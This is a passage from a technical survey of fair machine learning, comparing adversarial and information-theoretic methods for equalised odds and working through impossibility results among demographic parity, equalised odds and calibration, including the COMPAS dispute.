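On Adult, CFAIR-EO reduced the equalised-odds gap more than LAFTR did. Both trained the classifier with ordinary cross-entropy, so the difference must come from the adversaries. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons: two separate adversaries are stronger than one, and their cross-entropy loss is statistically efficient, meaning that with enough data it yields the most precise estimates.

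Madras and colleagues argued that cross-entropy can misdirect the adversary when one group is much larger than the other. This objection mostly does not apply to CFAIR-EO, because its adversaries weight both groups equally.

The efficiency argument is not very persuasive, because it applies to estimating a fixed model from a growing sample, whereas an adversary has to follow an encoder that keeps changing. Stronger gradients are a more likely explanation. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* reports that absolute error led to vanishing gradients when the adversary's output passed through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The paper replaced it with squared error, which keeps a theoretical guarantee because the best adversary's squared-error objective is an upper bound on the absolute-error objective.

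The number of adversaries matters less in theory, because a single adversary that receives Y can apply a different rule to each label. But the LAFTR adversary in this experiment may not have received Y, since Zhao and colleagues list the encoding as its only input. They could easily have left Y out, because the formula for LAFTR's training loss does not show it as an input, although Madras and colleagues state elsewhere in their paper that the adversary receives it. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) also omits Y from LAFTR's loss. The evidence is not conclusive, because the description of the COMPAS adversary appears to contain an error. It gives the input as 60 units, although the encoding there has 10.

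With the lender's three codes, leaving the label Y out of the adversary's input lowers its best score from 0.40 to 0.20. A High code is 30 percentage points more common in group 0 among people who would repay, but 10 points more common in group 1 among people who would default. Without Y, the adversary must make the same prediction for a given code in both cases, so the differences partly cancel. CFAIR-EO avoids this problem because each of its adversaries receives only examples with one label.

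Comparing the methods at the same λ is also complicated, because the same λ can put about twice as much pressure on CFAIR-EO's encoder. When an adversary outputs ½, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the number entering the sigmoid is 0.5, while the slope of absolute error is 0.25. A fairer test would compare accuracy at the same equalised-odds gap, and change the loss, the number of adversaries and the label input one at a time.

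## What objectives have replaced or refined the adversary?

Adversaries are hard to train, and the usual kind works poorly with continuous attributes such as age. Later objectives address one or both problems, but some target demographic parity even when their names or formulas suggest equalised odds.

| Objective | Criterion | Constrains | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with label-specific layers | Equalised odds | Z | Categorical, any number of groups |
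| Comparison with resampled attributes | Equalised odds | Ŷ | Any type in principle, binary in the experiments |
| Comparison with permuted attributes | Equalised odds | Ŷ | Several at once, continuous or categorical |
| Maximal-correlation penalty | Equalised odds if computed within each label, otherwise demographic parity | Ŷ or Z | Continuous or categorical |
| Conditional fairness bottleneck | Demographic parity | Z | Categorical in the experiments |
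| Quadratic programme | Equalised odds by assumption, plus approximate demographic parity | Z | Categorical, with as many values as the label |
| Certificate from held-out data | Demographic parity, extendable to equalised odds | Z | Categorical |

### An adversary with label-specific layers

LAFTR gives the adversary the label as an extra input, and CFAIR trains a separate adversary for each label. Han and colleagues combined the two ideas for text classifiers. Their adversary first transforms the encoding:

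Z′ = m(Z) + m_Y(Z)

Here m is a small network shared by everyone, and m_Y is a network used only for people with label Y. Another network predicts A from Z′. The best adversary of this form outputs P(A | Z, Y), so training against it pushes Z towards being independent of A given Y. Han and colleagues call their target equal opportunity, but they apply it to every class, which makes it equalised odds.

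The label-specific layers help because giving the adversary Y as an extra input may not be enough. If the adversary has no hidden layers, adding Y only shifts its output by a constant, but in the lender's example with three codes, the weight on a High code has to change sign with the label. An adversary with hidden layers can learn this reversal, though label-specific layers allow it directly.

The table gives results for the two tasks described earlier, predicting the sentiment of a tweet and the profession of a biography's subject. For each method, Han and colleagues used development data to choose the fairest model that lost at most 5% of accuracy, and averaged the results of five runs.

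| Adversary | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, fairness | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 61.2 | 81.5 | 55.5 |
| Label-blind | 68.1 | 92.9 | 77.2 | 62.0 |
| Label-blind, larger network | 72.5 | 92.0 | 77.9 | 62.1 |
| Label as extra input | 67.9 | 93.7 | 77.6 | 59.9 |
| One adversary per label | 68.3 | 95.3 | 77.6 | 65.5 |
| Shared and label-specific layers | 70.3 | 95.2 | 77.6 | 63.7 |

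The larger label-blind network had more parameters than the new adversary but was less fair on both tasks, so size alone does not explain the improvement. But most differences in fairness are small compared with the standard deviation across runs, which is 1 to 5 points. The clearest gain was in stability. On tweets, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10 points with the label-blind adversary and 0.5 with the new one.

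Separate adversaries were at least as fair as the new design in this comparison. Han and colleagues report that their design's overall trade-off was about one point better on average, but the advantage comes from the tweet data.

*Adversarial Stacked Auto-Encoders for Fair Representation Learning* (Kenfack, Khan and colleagues, 2021) refines the training instead. It trains one encoder against an adversary, then a second, smaller encoder on the first encoder's output against a new adversary. For equalised odds, each adversary also receives Y. The second encoding cannot contain information about A that the first lacks, so the second round of training can only remove information about A that the first left in.

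On the Adult dataset, the second level reduced the selection gap of a logistic regression from 0.51 to 0.21. But the gap on the raw data was 0.53, more than twice the difference in base rates, so the baseline was unusual. Kenfack and colleagues mention similar results for equalised odds, but their tables cover only demographic parity.

### Comparing real attributes with resampled ones

*Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) replaces the network that predicts A with a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish real triples (Ŷ, A, Y) from artificial ones (Ŷ, Ã, Y). For each person, the method draws the artificial attribute Ã from the distribution of A among people with the same label, without using Ŷ, so the artificial triples satisfy equalised odds. The predictor is trained to make the real and artificial triples indistinguishable.

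The justification is short. Equalised odds holds exactly when, for all values,

P(ŷ, a, y) = P(y) P(ŷ | y) P(a | y)

The right-hand side is the distribution of the artificial triples, so the two kinds of triple have the same distribution if and only if equalised odds holds.

When the lender's classifier approves the top 35 applicants in each group, it refuses 15 people who would repay, all from the first group. The first group contains 50 of the 70 people who would repay, so resampling assigns about 11 of the 15 to the first group and 4 to the second. Any triple with a refused applicant from the second group who would repay must therefore be artificial, and a discriminator can identify it with certainty.

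The full objective is

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × D

where D measures how different the two sets of triples are. The measure can be based on the discriminator's average of log d(Ŷ, A, Y) + log(1 − d(Ŷ, Ã, Y)), where d is its probability that a triple is real. With the best discriminator, this average depends on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, whereas the best label-aware adversary measures their Kullback–Leibler divergence.

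The practical advantage is that the discriminator only classifies data as real or artificial, whatever type of variable A is. If a car insurer charges the youngest and oldest drivers most, for example, a discriminator can detect that middle-aged drivers with high premiums occur only in the artificial data. Romano and colleagues also penalise the difference between Ŷ's covariance with the real attributes and its covariance with the artificial ones, which makes training more stable.

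They demonstrated the method on simulated data with a linear model and two features. The outcome depended only on the first feature for the majority, 90% of the population, while the minority's outcome depended equally strongly on the second. The table gives the root mean squared error.

| | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 1.79 | 4.96 | 2.29 |
| With the equalised-odds penalty | 3.35 | 3.07 | 3.33 |

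The penalty nearly equalised the errors, but it greatly increased the majority's error. The increase came from using one linear formula for both groups, not from equalised odds. A predictor with separate coefficients for each group would satisfy equalised odds and have an error of about 1 in both groups, the size of the random noise.

Romano and colleagues also use artificial attributes to test any finished predictor. They train a model to predict Ŷ from A and Y, then compare its error on the real attributes with its errors on many artificial copies. If the real attributes almost always give a lower error, Ŷ depends on A beyond what Y explains. In the simulation, the p-value rose from 0.001 without the penalty to 0.452 with it. (The formula in the preprint reverses the inequality, which would give clear violations a p-value near 1.) A high p-value means only that the test found no violation,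 which is weak evidence of fairness when the test set is small.

On medical-expenditure and crime data, their method predicted slightly better than adversarial debiasing and a maximal-correlation penalty over 20 random splits. Every experiment used a binary attribute.

### Permuting the attributes instead

Resampling requires the distribution of A given Y, which is hard to estimate when A consists of several attributes. Lai and Guan (2024) avoid this step in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*. They exchange the observed attributes between people, with probabilities that depend on their labels. For persons i and j, the odds of exchanging attributes rather than leaving them in place are

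[p(yᵢ | aⱼ) p(yⱼ | aᵢ)] / [p(yᵢ | aᵢ) p(yⱼ | aⱼ)]

The correct odds have this form with p(a | y) in place of p(y | a). By Bayes' rule, p(a | y) = p(y | a) p(a) / p(y), and the extra factors cancel because the same attributes and labels appear in the numerator and denominator. The method therefore needs only a model that predicts one label from any number of attributes. If the label takes only a few values, a designer can shuffle A among people with the same label without the model.

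In simulations with up to ten attributes and 500 training examples, the method nearly matched a version that used the true distribution. Resampling fell further behind as the number of attributes grew. Lai and Guan also predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities, treating the percentages of African American, Hispanic and Asian residents jointly as protected attributes. Their method had a better trade-off than resampling or a maximal-correlation penalty, especially with all three attributes. But the correlation penalty in this comparison averaged three separate coefficients, so it could miss dependence on a combination of attributes.

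On 5,278 COMPAS records, with race and sex as binary attributes, permutation performed about as well as a non-adversarial method designed for such data. Permutation therefore seems to have an advantage with complicated attributes, but not in the usual two-group problem.

### Penalising the maximal correlation

Ordinary correlation detects only linear relationships. The Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi coefficient, or maximal correlation, is the highest correlation that any transformations of two variables can reach:

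HGR(U, V) = sup over f and g of corr(f(U), g(V))

*A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the maximal correlation coefficient is zero if and only if the variables are independent, and that it applies to both continuous and discrete data. In the insurer's case, age may be uncorrelated with the premium, but distance from middle age is strongly correlated with it.

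The difficulty is finding the best f and g. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments*, instead penalise an upper bound on the coefficient. A bound of this kind follows from the χ² divergence:

HGR(U, V)² ≤ Σ p(u, v)² / [p(u) p(v)] − 1

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. Mary and colleagues estimate their penalty on small batches, so they can use it to train deep networks. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) offer two methods in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*. One estimates the χ² divergence with a neural network, and the other trains adversarial networks to find f and g. The second method still has an adversary, but its task is to maximise a correlation rather than to predict A.

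Whether the penalty targets equalised odds depends on where the designer computes it. For two binary variables, the maximal correlation is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so it is easy to calculate for the lender.

| | Classifier satisfying equalised odds | Classifier satisfying demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.22 | 0 |
| Applicants who would repay | 0 | 0.33 |
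| Applicants who would default | 0 | 0.29 |

A penalty computed over all applicants would favour the second classifier, while one computed within each label would favour the first. Grari, Ruf and colleagues seek demographic parity, which is independence between the output and A without conditioning on Y. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (2020) uses the same coefficient to learn representations.

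*Rényi Fair Inference* (2019) also covers the conditional case. In its experiments, a classifier with this penalty was more accurate than its competitors at a given equalised-odds violation, but the paper left continuous attributes for future work. Romano and colleagues used Mary and colleagues' penalty for equalised odds with continuous outcomes. Lai and Guan point out that its main limitation is its reliance on a density estimate that becomes difficult with several attributes.

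### Conditional mutual information, and what it is conditional on

For an encoding, equalised odds at every classifier corresponds to I(Z; A | Y) = 0, by the same entropy argument as for Ŷ. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2020) use conditional mutual information differently in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness*. Their conditional fairness bottleneck is the problem

minimise I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A, Y), subject to I(Z; Y | A) ≥ r

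The first term removes information about the group, and the second removes details of the record that don't help predict the label. The constraint keeps at least a minimum amount of information about the label beyond what the group reveals.

The term that hides A is not conditioned on Y, so the objective targets demographic parity. It would therefore penalise an encoder that outputs each applicant's true label, because in the lender example that encoder has I(Z; A) = 0.693 − 0.642 = 0.051.

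By the chain rule for mutual information, the problem has a simpler equivalent:

minimise I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y | A), with β ≥ 1

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues replace both terms with bounds that a network can optimise. The loss penalises the information that the encoder's output Z keeps about X, and a decoder predicts Y from Z and A together. Because the decoder already has A, repeating A in Z does not improve the prediction. All the networks minimise the same loss, so the method avoids the instability of a minimax problem.

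However, the encoding may be less useful to a vendor who does not know A. For example, an applicant's rank within their group, as assigned by the lender, determines whether they would repay when combined with A, but without A every classifier errs on at least 15% of applicants.

On the Adult dataset, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compared their encoding with one from the clustering method Learning Fair Representations (LFR). A random forest recovered sex with 62% accuracy from their encoding and 98% from the LFR encoding. But hiding sex better did not consistently reduce the equalised-odds gap, which was smaller on their encoding with a logistic regression (0.09 compared with 0.18) but larger with a random forest (0.09 compared with 0.07).

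### A constraint that holds by assumption

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025) put the right quantity into the problem in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*. They maximise I(Z; Y), the encoding's information about the label, subject to three constraints:

- equalised odds, I(Z; A | Y) = 0;
- compression, I(X; Z) ≤ r;
- a limit on how far group proportions may vary between encodings, Σₐ [P(a | z) − P(a)]² / P(a) ≤ ε² for every z.

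They also assume that X and A are independent given Y, and that the encoder has access only to X. These assumptions already imply equalised odds:

P(z | a, y) = Σₓ P(z | x) P(x | a, y) = Σₓ P(z | x) P(x | y) = P(z | y)

The first step holds because the encoder uses only X, and the second follows from the independence assumption. The result holds for every encoder, including one that passes on the raw records, so the equalised-odds constraint excludes none of them. Without the limit on group proportions, the problem becomes the ordinary information bottleneck, which seeks the most informative encoding for a given amount of compression.

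Therefore, only the limit on group proportions enforces fairness, and it is an approximate form of demographic parity. At ε = 0, every encoding must contain the groups in their overall proportions, which makes Z independent of A.

The independence assumption also excludes the problem fair representations are meant to solve. It means that, among people who would repay, an applicant's record gives no clue to their group. Redundant encodings, such as an occupation more common in one group, violate this assumption.

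The mathematics is simple when ε is small. Zamani and colleagues write P(a | z) as P(a) plus a small deviation and approximate the logarithms in the mutual information. The objective becomes quadratic in the deviations, and the best direction for them comes from a singular vector of a matrix built from P(A | Y), P(A) and P(Y). When A is binary and the compression limit is not binding, the solution is

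I(Z; Y) ≈ ½ ε² σ²

where σ is the corresponding singular value. The derivation requires invertible matrices, so X, A and Y must all have the same number of possible values. With a binary label and two groups, a lender could have only two kinds of applicant record.

In their numerical example, σ is 3.2034 and ε runs from 0.005 to 0.05. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives 0.0128 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). But X contains only 0.0095 nats of information about Y, and no encoding of X can contain more. The sufficient condition in their theorem holds only for ε below about 0.013. They do say the approximation is close only when ε is small.

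### Certificates from held-out data

Most of these methods leave a data owner unsure whether an encoding that looked fair in training will remain fair on new people. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. The owner chooses a maximum gap ε and an error probability δ, and the procedure has four steps:

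1. Divide the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Train an encoder on the training part, keeping its estimated gap below ε with some margin.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a new adversary on the same part to predict A.
4. Apply the adversary to the test part and compute a confidence interval for the gap between the groups in how often it predicts A = 1.

If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, the owner releases the encoder. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found". It does not try another encoder on the same test data, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

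The certificate covers demographic parity. If the adversary is optimal, the probability of releasing an encoder that allows a selection gap above ε is at most δ.

Luo and colleagues extend the method to error rates in an appendix, provided the task's labels are available. For equal opportunity, the owner runs the test only on people with Y = 1. For equalised odds, the owner runs it once for each label, allowing an error probability of δ/2 each time, so the total is at most δ.

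The extension is valid but needs much more data. In the experiment on Adult, only about 90 of the roughly 2,500 people in the test set are high-earning women. If the adversary's predictions are evenly split, the 95% confidence interval for the gap among high earners is about ±11 percentage points. An encoder with no gap would then usually fail a test with ε = 0.08.

The assumption about the adversary is a more serious limitation. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate the best adversary, and the confidence interval accounts for chance in the test data but not for the error in that approximation.

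An earlier method, FARE, restricts the encoding to a finite set of values. With few enough values, one can find the best adversary by counting how many members of each group have each value, as in the lender's example with three codes. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, however, FARE's certified limits were often several times larger than the desired ε.

Luo and colleagues tested their method on Adult, Heritage Health and a newer census dataset, with δ = 0.1 and 20 training runs per setting. It returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs and kept the selection gap below ε at least 90% of the time. LAFTR and CFAIR often met this limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data. However, CFAIR targets equalised odds, which this test of demographic parity does not measure. Twenty runs are too few to confirm the guaranteed maximum failure rate of 10%, because even with no failures the true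 rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

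## Which fairness criteria cannot hold together?

When base rates differ, any two of demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration within groups conflict. The table applies each criterion to a score S between 0 and 1. Demographic parity then means that S is independent of A, and equalised odds means that S is independent of A given Y.

| Pair of criteria | Scores that satisfy both when base rates differ |
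|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalised odds | Only scores unrelated to the label |
| Equalised odds and calibration | Only a perfect score |
| Demographic parity and calibration | None |

The last conflict, between calibration and demographic parity, is the easiest to prove. A calibrated score averages 0.50 in a group where 50% would repay and 0.20 in a group where 20% would, but demographic parity requires equal averages. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) noted this conflict and proved the one between equalised odds and calibration, in response to a public argument about COMPAS.

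### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk COMPAS score. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at the same rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both sides' claims about COMPAS on data from 6,150 defendants and found that both were right. COMPAS was roughly calibrated for both races, and it satisfied predictive parity if "high-risk" meant a score above 4 or any higher cut-off on the ten-point scale. Error rates differed between the races across the range of cut-offs, and Black defendants' longer criminal records did not fully explain the difference. Among people who did not reoffend,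 the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. Call the share of positive predictions that are correct the precision, which is what predictive parity compares. With base rate p, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, a group has pt correct positive predictions for every (1 − p)f wrong ones, so

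precision / (1 − precision) = [p / (1 − p)] × [t / f]

In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The odds of reoffending are therefore 1.04 and 0.64, a ratio of 1.6. If precision is equal for both groups, the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate must be 1.6 times as high for white defendants. For example, if both groups had a precision of 59% and a true positive rate of 60%, the false positive rate would be 43% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants.

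A classifier that makes no false positives is an exception. A lender that approved 40% of the good applicants in each group and no defaulters would satisfy equalised odds with 100% precision in both groups, although it would refuse most good applicants. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the only other exception is a classifier with no true positives.

Predictive parity can also coexist with demographic parity. When the lender ranks applicants perfectly within each group and approves the top 20 from each, selection rates are equal and precision is 100% in both groups. But the share of refusals that are correct is 62.5% in one group and 100% in the other. If those shares also had to match, the two criteria could no longer hold together.

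### Precision on the Adult dataset

The two classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on Adult show what equalising error rates can do to precision.

| | Women, no adversary | Men, no adversary | Women, with adversary | Men, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds, p/(1 − p) | 0.122 | 0.428 | 0.122 | 0.428 |
| t/f | 22.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Precision | 73.0% | 74.7% | 51.1% | 77.5% |

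The base-rate odds of being a high earner are 3.5 times as high for men as for women. Without the adversary, t/f was 3.2 times as high for women, which almost cancelled this difference and left precision nearly equal. The adversary brought the two values of t/f closer together, so most of the difference in base rates reappeared in precision. Almost half of the women whom the debiased classifier labelled high earners were not high earners. Even if both sexes had the debiased classifier's overall rates (t = 56.3% and f = 6.8%), precision would be 50% for women and 78% for men.

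Zhang and colleagues did not train the first classifier for equal precision. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) suggests a partial explanation: models with low prediction error are often calibrated within groups without extra effort. Calibration does not guarantee equal precision, though, because precision also depends on how the scores above the cut-off are distributed. The first classifier did not satisfy the stricter form of predictive parity, because its predictions of low income were correct for 94.7% of women and 85.3% of men.

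The same arithmetic affects a data owner who sells encodings. If Z is independent of A given Y, the odds of repayment for people with the same encoding still differ between the groups by the ratio of the groups' base-rate odds, which is 4 for the lender. A vendor who learns A therefore has a financial reason to apply a stricter threshold to the second group, which would violate equalised odds. Kleinberg and colleagues raise this concern about uncalibrated scores in general.

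### Demographic parity with equalised odds

The identity for the selection gap also holds for encodings. Take any set S of encodings. Let uₐ be the probability that an encoding falls in S among people in group a who would repay, and vₐ the same probability among those who would default. These take the places of the true and false positive rates, so

P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) − P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) = p₀(u₀ − u₁) + (1 − p₀)(v₀ − v₁) + (p₀ − p₁)(u₁ − v₁)

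As before, the first two terms on the right compare people with the same label. The last term is the base-rate gap times the predictive signal, u₁ − v₁, which measures how much more often an encoding falls in S for people who would repay than for people who would not.

Suppose Z meets the targets for both demographic parity and equalised odds. The left side is then zero, and so are the first two terms on the right. Since the base rates differ, u₁ must equal v₁. Equalised odds also requires u₀ = u₁ and v₀ = v₁, so all four probabilities are equal. This is true for every set S, so Z contains no information about who would repay.

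A score that gives everyone the same value satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, although Kleinberg and colleagues describe the two criteria as simply inconsistent. Such a score is useless, so this exception matters little in practice.

Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that fair feature learning, as researchers usually pose it, is impossible, but their conclusion depends on requiring demographic parity and equalised odds at once. Edwards and Storkey's method aims only at demographic parity, and CFAIR only at equalised odds. A representation can satisfy either criterion alone and still carry useful information. For example, the lender's within-group ranks satisfy demographic parity, and an encoding that consists of the true label satisfies equalised odds.

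### How much of both can a classifier keep?

The identity also limits classifiers that come close to both criteria. Let S be the set of encodings that a classifier approves. The two within-label terms are then a weighted average of the error-rate gaps, which cannot exceed the larger gap. Therefore

selection gap + larger error-rate gap ≥ |p₀ − p₁| × |t − f|

where t and f are the rates of either group. Here is the inequality on Zhang and colleagues' tables.

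| | No adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Selection gap | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Larger error-rate gap | 0.082 | 0.011 |
| Sum of the two gaps | 0.254 | 0.111 |
| Minimum possible sum | about 0.10 | about 0.094 |

The inequality follows from algebra and holds for any such table, so this example illustrates the theorem but does not test it. The debiased classifier's two gaps added up to less than 0.02 above the minimum, so their sum could not have fallen much further unless the classifier predicted less well. A classifier with the same t − f, about 0.49, and no selection gap would have an error-rate gap of at least 9 points.

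A classifier that satisfies equalised odds exactly is always at the minimum. Matsui Smola and Smola point out that such a classifier can shrink its selection gap by ignoring some applicants' records. If the lender kept its first classifier but refused a random half of all applicants, t would fall from 80% to 40%, f from 10% to 5%, and the selection gap from 21 points to 10.5. Error rates would remain equal and the sum would still be the smallest possible for the new t − f, but the lender would be turning away half of its good customers at random.

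### Why equalised odds and calibration require a perfect score

Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would default. Under equalised odds, both groups have the same y and the same x. Under calibration, the average score in each group equals its base rate:

pₐy + (1 − pₐ)x = pₐ

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives (p₀ − p₁)(y − x) = p₀ − p₁. Since the base rates differ, y − x = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so y = 1 and x = 0. Because y and x are average scores, everyone who would repay must score exactly 1 and everyone who would default must score 0.

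This proof applies to any score, whether a person or an algorithm produces it. It requires only that the average scores match, a weaker condition than equalised odds that Kleinberg and colleagues call balance for the positive and negative classes. It also needs less than full calibration. Matsui Smola and Smola observe that the proof still works if the average score exceeds the base rate by the same amount in both groups, a result that Stewart and colleagues published in 2024.

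The lender's first classifier, whose decisions satisfy equalised odds, illustrates the conflict. To calibrate its scores within each group, the lender would give approved applicants scores of 0.89 in the first group and 0.67 in the second, and refused applicants scores of 0.18 and 0.05. The average score of people who would repay would then be 0.75 in the first group but only 0.54 in the second.

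However, a lender can use a calibrated score to make decisions that satisfy equalised odds. If it approves everyone with a score above 0.5, it approves the same people as before. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives the general condition for a cut-off c. In each group, precision must be at least c, and the share of refusals that are correct must be greater than 1 − c. For these decisions, any cut-off between about 0.18 and 0.67 works. The equality depends on the cut-off, because a more cautious lender using 0.7 would approve nobody from the second group.

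### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A designer who insists on calibration can still equalise one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, define a score's generalised false positive rate as x and its generalised false negative rate as 1 − y. The calibration equation then becomes

1 − y = [(1 − p)/p] × x

On a graph of the two error rates, each group's calibrated scores lie on a straight line through the origin, with slope 1 for the lender's first group and 4 for the second. The lines meet only at the origin, where both error rates are zero. This also proves that equalised odds with calibration requires a perfect score. But a horizontal or vertical line can cross both lines away from the origin, so calibrated scores can still have one of the two error rates equal across the groups.

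Pleiss and colleagues take a random share of the group with the lower error rate and replace their scores with the group's base rate. This makes the score less informative for that group and raises its error rate, but preserves calibration. They prove that no other calibrated solution has lower error, assuming that the designer can't improve the score for the other group.

Equalising an error rate can make the scores much less accurate. With the lender's calibrated scores, the generalised false negative rate is 0.25 for the first group and 0.46 for the second. To equalise these rates, the lender would have to discard the scores of 82% of the first group and give those applicants a score of 0.50 instead. The first group's generalised false positive rate would then rise from 0.25 to 0.46, while the second group's stayed at 0.11. The lender could not equalise the false positive rates instead,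 because the second group's rate would have to rise from 0.11 to 0.25, and even giving everyone in that group its base rate as a score raises it only to 0.20.

Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle on COMPAS, where they could not equalise the generalised false positive rates while keeping calibration. On Adult, they could equalise the false negative rates of men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. The method did little harm only on a heart disease dataset, where they equalised a weighted sum of the two rates that was already similar in both age groups. They also prove that equalising two different weighted sums again requires a perfect score. They conclude that choosing either calibration or equal error rates may be better than seeking a compromise.

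### Can a longer checklist certify fairness?

According to Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem, a model can satisfy every fairness criterion on a finite list and still violate another one if two groups' data have different distributions. Testing more criteria does not remove this possibility.

In the theorem, a criterion is a function c of a person's record, and it holds if the average of c is the same in both groups. For demographic parity, c is 1 if the classifier approves the record and 0 otherwise. The proof uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two records are, to represent each group's distribution and each criterion as a vector. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. The difference between the groups' averages of c is the dot product of the criterion's vector with δ, so the criterion holds when its vector is perpendicular to δ.

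If every criterion on the list holds, each criterion's vector is perpendicular to δ. The criterion whose vector points along δ fails, because the dot product of a nonzero vector with itself is positive, so it cannot be on the list.

The theorem assumes that the groups differ and that the kernel gives different distributions different vectors. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that two different groups can pass any finite list of criteria, provided the data can take infinitely many values. They divide part of the data into m + 2 regions and change how common each region is in one group. A list of m criteria, together with the rule that probabilities sum to 1, imposes only m + 1 linear equations, so some change satisfies them all.

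This second result fails when the data take only a few values. If an encoding has three codes, as in the earlier lender example, checking that two of them are equally common in both groups proves that the third is too.

A version of the theorem applies among people with the same label, so if a score can take infinitely many values, equal error rates at a few cut-offs don't prove equal error rates at every cut-off. An owner whose vendors may choose their own cut-offs can't rely on checking only a few.

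In other respects, the theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it treats any difference between the groups' data as unfairness. The violated criterion could therefore concern something irrelevant, such as the average length of applicants' surnames. Matsui Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether a difference matters depends on the application. A lender that wants equalised odds for one yes-or-no classifier needs to compare only the groups' true positive rates and their false positive rates.

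They also use the theorem to derive approximate versions of the classical conflicts, but these can be weak. If a calibrated score satisfies the best possible list of m criteria for equalised odds, its average distance from the true label is at most

1 / (√(m + 1) × |p₀ − p₁|)

With 99 criteria and the lender's base rates, this limit is 0.33. Giving everyone in the second group a score of 0.20 already achieves an average distance of 0.32.

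### Do small violations make the conflict harmless?

Most users do not need exact equality. For a calibrated score, Matsui Smola and Smola's results imply a simple limit. If the groups' average scores differ by at most d among people with the same label, then in each group

generalised false positive rate + generalised false negative rate ≤ d / |p₀ − p₁|

The sum is 1 for a score that gives everyone their group's base rate. With d = 0.03 and base rates 30 percentage points apart, the sum can be at most 0.10, which requires a nearly perfect score. If the base rates are only 5 points apart, the limit is 0.60, which a mediocre score can meet.

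Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about precision in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision that are arithmetically possible when each may differ between groups by up to a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found many combinations when the groups' base rates were up to 10 points apart, and in some cases up to 20. They found more when the base rates were close to 50%.

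Precision depends on a group's base rate as well as its true and false positive rates. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 10% in both groups. If the base rates are 40% and 50%, precision is 84% and 89%, so the two groups are within 5 points of each other on all three measures. If the base rates are 10% and 20%, precision is 47% and 67%, a gap of 20 points.

Bell and colleagues then searched five datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and US census records. For each of 32 combinations of task and sensitive attribute, they used an optimisation program to look for a group of k people whose selection would approximately satisfy all three criteria. The program failed at every k for only three combinations, including a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. The program succeeded over a wide range of k for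 commuting times in New York, where the largest gap between racial groups was 21 points but the base rates ranged from 49% to 69%.

These results show that suitable selections exist, but not that a classifier can learn to make them. The program chose people using their true outcomes, which a classifier has to predict. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a classifier that makes such selections. They also note that dividing people by both race and sex generally increases the largest difference in base rates, which leaves fewer solutions.

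When error rates are low, a designer should look at the ratio between groups' error rates as well as the difference. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap in false positive rates of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the context. Zhang and colleagues' classifier without an adversary had gaps of 6.7 points in false positive rates, 8.2 in false negative rates and 1.7 in precision, so it would meet a 10-point tolerance on all three. Yet it was almost four times as likely to wrongly predict a high income for low-earning men as for low-earning women.

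### Choosing a criterion for the setting

If the base rates are far apart, someone has to decide which criterion to give up. For COMPAS, Chouldechova describes letting either the false negative rates, the false positive rates or precision differ between groups. Keeping precision at 59% while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. Chouldechova prefers to let precision differ, at least in some cases, because even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

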